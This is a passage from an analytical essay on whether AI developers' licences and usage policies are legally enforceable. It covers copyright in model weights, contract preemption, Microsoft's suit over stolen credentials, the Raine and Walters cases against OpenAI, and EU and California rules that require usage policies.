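A licence gives permission to do something that the law would otherwise forbid. A novelist can license a film company to adapt a book because copyright law forbids adapting it without permission. Henderson and Lemley ask what an AI developer owns that could be licensed in this way, and consider the model's outputs, weights and training data, and the software that runs it.

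A developer's claim to copyright is easiest to rule out for outputs. The US Copyright Office said in 2023 that a work needs a human author, and compared a prompt to the instructions a customer gives a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem in the style of Shakespeare doesn't choose the rhymes, and the developer has even less to do with them. Most developers don't claim to own outputs. OpenAI's terms assign the user all its rights in them, "if any".

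It is less clear whether copyright protects a model's weights. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but a program sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a set of weights is arguably a long procedure for turning a request into an answer. The best counterargument is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, although hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is translated from something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. The distinction seems sensible, but they offer it as the likely answer, not as settled law.

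Developers took most of their training data from other people, so they can't easily claim that the weights contain a collection of their own work. Making that claim would also help the authors who are suing them for copying. Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but this software is simple, and users can replace it with someone else's.

Licences such as RAILs rely mainly on copyright for their legal force. A user who breaks the terms loses permission to use the model and becomes an infringer. If the weights have no copyright, the user never needed permission, so breaking the terms does not infringe copyright.

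### What a contract can add

A contract can be valid without copyright as long as the parties agree to it. Anthropic makes new users accept its terms, and anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the licence. Courts usually enforce agreements of this kind.

Courts don't enforce usage terms against people who never agreed to them, such as those who downloaded the first LLaMA from a torrent. The same problem arises with outputs, since a company that has never opened a ChatGPT account can train a model on answers that other people have posted online.

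Even someone who agreed to the terms may have a defence. Copyright law deliberately leaves some things free for anyone to copy, and courts sometimes refuse to enforce a state-law contract that takes that freedom away. Lawyers call this preemption, and federal appeals courts disagree about how far it goes. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit held that a contract between two parties was different enough from copyright to be enforced. In 2022 the Second Circuit reached the opposite result in a case about Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms, but Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court wouldn't let it use a contract to control who copied them.

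A California judge, William Alsup, added a broader objection in a 2024 ruling against the social network X, which had sued a company for collecting public posts. Alsup wrote that X was trying to set up "its own private copyright system" through terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users. He distinguished such terms from contracts negotiated between two sophisticated parties, so by his reasoning Anthropic's limits for the Pentagon would be easier to enforce than its public usage policy.

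Henderson and Lemley conclude that bans on training a competing model are the least likely to hold up in court. A developer that enforces one is trying to avoid competition by stopping customers from reusing text the developer doesn't own, which may also cause trouble under antitrust law. Bans on fraud or impersonation have a better chance because they concern harm done with the text rather than copying. If this is right, the clause that Anthropic has worked hard to enforce is among its weakest, which would help explain why the company relied on account bans, product changes and lobbying.

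A December 2025 ruling supports the same conclusion. The publisher Ziff Davis had sued OpenAI for taking its articles, claiming, among other things, that OpenAI had unfairly enriched itself. MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim as preempted. He also dismissed a claim based on robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away, and compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign.

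OpenAI won those points as the company accused of copying. If it sued a rival for distilling ChatGPT, the rival could cite the ruling on preemption against it. Henderson and Lemley had expected AI companies to hesitate to sue for this reason. The companies train their models on other people's websites, many of which now have terms against AI training, so they could lose access to a lot of data if courts upheld terms of use. A developer that cares about a breach may therefore still not enforce the clause, for fear of setting a precedent.

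Other laws are little help to developers. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, people allowed to use a website don't break the law against computer hacking merely by using it in a way the owner forbids. Tricking a chatbot with a prompt probably isn't hacking either, but logging in with a stolen password is.

### Microsoft goes to court

Henderson and Lemley's finding that no model developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms needs some qualification. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia over their use of AI services, including the one it uses to sell access to OpenAI's models.

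Microsoft says in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that a cybercrime network collected customers' login details that had leaked onto public sites, used them to get into AI services, altered what the services could do and resold the access. The network also gave buyers instructions for making forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the network depended on. By February 2025 Microsoft had identified four of the defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its complaint also links the Hong Kong defendant to what appear to be stolen Google credentials.

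Microsoft says this activity broke both US law and its own usage policy. But breaking into a service with stolen credentials is illegal whether or not the service has a usage policy, so the case doesn't show what a court would do about a paying customer who made the same images from their own account. Henderson and Lemley had expected claims about getting round a login to do better than claims about misuse, and Microsoft chose a case of the stronger kind. It was also suing as the seller of another company's models. Their finding still holds in a narrower form, because Microsoft's suit was mainly about a break-in.

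Microsoft describes the suit as a powerful deterrent. Members of the group blamed each other, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to inform on the rest. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online. This shows that the suit frightened people, which an account ban seldom does. But Microsoft gives no figures for how many images the group's customers made before and after the suit.

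Developers of open-weight models have done much less to enforce their terms. Meta stopped sending takedown notices for the first LLaMA as copies spread and people began to contest the notices, according to Henderson and Lemley. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids harassment, but the lawsuit against the operators of websites that made sexual deepfakes with modified open models came from the San Francisco City Attorney. The suit, filed in August 2024, was brought under California's law on unfair business practices, which applies whether or not anyone accepted a licence.

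### Raine v. OpenAI

Developers have another reason to write usage terms if the terms protect them in court. The clearest test so far is the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company pay for a defective product even if it wasn't careless (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)).

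In November, OpenAI answered that the death was a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. OpenAI also argued that Raine had broken its terms, which barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work.

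The family's argument is stronger. If ChatGPT urged Raine to get help more than 100 times, it had evidently detected talk of self-harm repeatedly while the account stayed open. OpenAI had good reasons not to enforce its self-harm rule by closing the account, since cutting off a suicidal teenager could make things worse. But a rule that the company sensibly chose not to enforce against a user is a poor reason to blame that user afterwards. The liability explanation predicts that companies will use policies this way, and it is hard to see how this use could have protected Raine.

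No court is known to have ruled on the argument by early December 2026. In February, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped Raine's case with eleven others, although Raine's father objected. It also halted all twelve cases, including any challenges to the legal claims, until a judge was assigned to the group.

Rulings in similar cases have concerned other questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) covers one of two suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In April, a federal judge refused to pause the suit over Soelberg's death while a state court dealt with the suit over his mother's death.

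A defence based on the user's breach should be weaker when the victim is someone else, who may never have agreed to ChatGPT's terms. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI reportedly argues instead that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiff, whose husband died in the shooting, has told the court that free speech rights don't protect the company either, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

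Courts will have many more chances to decide what legal effect the terms have. In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought new cases against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### Whether judges give credit for a document

Edelman theorises that judges come to accept an organisation's policy as evidence of good conduct without asking whether it works. The closest thing to a test of this theory is a libel case in Georgia. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement.

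OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because its terms warned users that ChatGPT makes things up. The judge refused in January 2024, Ballard Spahr reports. OpenAI also pointed out that its terms make users "responsible" for what ChatGPT writes for them, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*.

OpenAI won in May 2025, and this time the court gave weight to the warnings. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the decision, the warnings helped to show that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, and they counted against the claim that OpenAI had been negligent. The summary doesn't list the clause making users responsible among the court's grounds.

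This partly matches what Edelman described. The court gave OpenAI credit for its documents, but it also looked at what had happened. ChatGPT had told the journalist that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit, the journalist worked out within an hour and a half that the answer was false, and Walters admitted he had suffered no damage. The court also considered how hard OpenAI had worked to reduce errors, though the evidence for this came from OpenAI's own expert, and Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done.

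A warning also differs from a usage rule in that it can protect people simply because they read it, as the journalist's scepticism suggests, while a ban on fraud does not stop a fraudster who reads it and carries on. A commentary from the think tank AEI (2025) praised the Walters ruling for encouraging companies to warn users and to make their models more accurate. Warnings cost companies much less than improving accuracy, so the ruling's effect will depend on whether later courts insist on evidence of improved accuracy. They are free to do so, because the ruling came from a single state trial court.

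### Terms that move the losses

*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) provides broader evidence that developers write their terms with lawsuits in mind. All 86 generative AI tools in the study had terms, and nearly all of those terms let the provider demand compensation from users in some circumstances, for example if a user unknowingly infringed someone's copyright. A substantial majority barred users from suing for negligence, capped the damages they could win and made them bring any case in the provider's home jurisdiction.

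The terms were milder than usual in some respects. About 51 per cent required arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case, and 47 per cent barred users from suing as a group, compared with 66 and 65 per cent in an earlier survey of companies in other industries. Still, the overall pattern is what one would expect if lawyers were managing legal risk. It doesn't explain why the same companies ban harassment or weapons work, because Newman and Sawicki studied clauses on copyright and disputes, not lists of forbidden uses.

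They propose that lawmakers void some of the one-sided clauses and consider penalties for companies that use too many of them. They argue that voiding a clause isn't enough, because earlier research found that a term may deter people even when no court would enforce it.

A usage policy could be useful even if it is unenforceable. Henderson and Lemley point out that companies may obey doubtful terms to avoid a lawsuit they would probably win, and cite research finding that people feel bound by contracts that the law wouldn't enforce. A void ban on harassment can stop a cautious company from building a harassment tool, just as a void waiver can stop an injured customer from suing. Such terms work on people who worry about breaking a contract, which probably doesn't describe the group that Microsoft sued.

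Usage terms also deter some people they shouldn't, including researchers. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to remove safety measures and makes no exception for researchers who want to test them. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once warned users that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You". Researchers were studying whether image models reproduce protected work at the time, and Midjourney removed the sentence after they complained.

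### Laws that ask for a policy

Some laws now give developers a reason to have a usage policy, whether or not a court would enforce it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the model's acceptable use policy. A developer can meet this requirement without having any staff to enforce the policy.

But the Act gives developers of open-weight models a reason to drop use restrictions. It exempts open-source models from the documentation duty unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission took the view that a licence that restricts use, for example to research only, doesn't qualify as open source. A developer can therefore avoid the paperwork by switching from a restricted licence to Apache 2.0. This may have made permissive licences more attractive, although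 Google said it dropped Gemma's restrictions to give developers more freedom.

California's AI Transparency Act goes further than the EU rule because it requires a particular licence clause and some enforcement of it. In the version that Henderson and Lemley quote, a developer that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the system able to add hidden markers that identify content as AI-generated. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled this capability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

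Henderson and Lemley doubt this will achieve much because it relies on licences that may be unenforceable. They may be a little too pessimistic, since the Act itself requires the licensee to stop, so that part of the duty doesn't rest on the contract alone. A bigger weakness is that the developer only has to act on what it knows, and the quoted provisions don't require it to check. A developer can avoid having to revoke licences by not looking at what licensees do, so the rule gives it the same reason to avoid inspection that Meyer and Rowan saw in schools and hospitals.

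Courts can also order a developer to act. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge told OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until a hearing in May. His ex-girlfriend had sued the company, saying he had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

| Source of the duty | What the developer must do | What triggers it |
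|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Include its usage policy in technical documentation | Offering a general-purpose model that isn't exempt |
| California AI Transparency Act | Put a clause about hidden markers in its licences | Licensing the system to others |
| California AI Transparency Act | Revoke a licence within 96 hours | Knowing that a licensee has disabled the marker |
| San Francisco court order | Keep one account suspended | A lawsuit by the alleged victim |

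The first two duties require a document, and the last two require enforcement. None of the four requires a developer to search for violations, which is the most expensive part of enforcement.

### Leaving misuse to the law

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute binds people who never accepted a licence, and voters have some say over it. The effect of private terms depends on whether the company chooses to enforce them, and Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce bans on competition long before bans on harmful uses. Many of the worst uses that the policies forbid, such as making child sexual abuse material, are already crimes.

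Henderson and Lemley admit that relying on statutes instead of usage terms has drawbacks. Usage policies can prohibit some hate speech and disinformation that the US constitution prevents lawmakers from banning. Lawmakers can also overreach, and Henderson and Lemley oppose proposals to ban open models. Their case for statutes is strongest for sexual deepfakes made with downloaded models, where the licensor can't see the user and the victim has no contract to rely on. It is weaker for hosted models, because the developer can close an account in minutes while a prosecutor may need months. Statutes also have to be enforced, and the response to Grok was slow.

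### Legal risk and the predictions

The court cases support the legal-risk explanation better than they support decoupling. OpenAI has cited its terms against both Walters and the Raine family, and most providers' terms shift losses to the user. The two explanations overlap in Raine's case, where OpenAI invoked a rule that it had apparently made little effort to enforce against him.

A test that Henderson and Lemley describe gives some support to prediction 2 (little inspection). Models readily gave medical, legal and financial advice although their developers' terms restricted it, so the developers hadn't built safeguards for those rules. The statutes also give developers a reason not to inspect. The EU's treatment of restricted licences could lead developers to drop clauses that become costly, as prediction 5 says, but no developer is known to have changed its licence for that reason.

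Microsoft's suit is evidence both for and against Prediction 4, which is about developers putting their own interests first. The suit protected paying customers from theft and celebrities from sexual deepfakes, and we can't tell which mattered more to the company. The stalking case fits Prediction 3 (outside trigger) only loosely, since OpenAI had already suspended the account when the judge ruled. For Prediction 1, the EU rules should make the texts less alike over time, because they reward open-weight developers for leaving restrictions out, but it is too early to see whether they have. Prediction 6, on enforcement without effect, is untested because nobody has measured whether any of these lawsuits reduced the harm.
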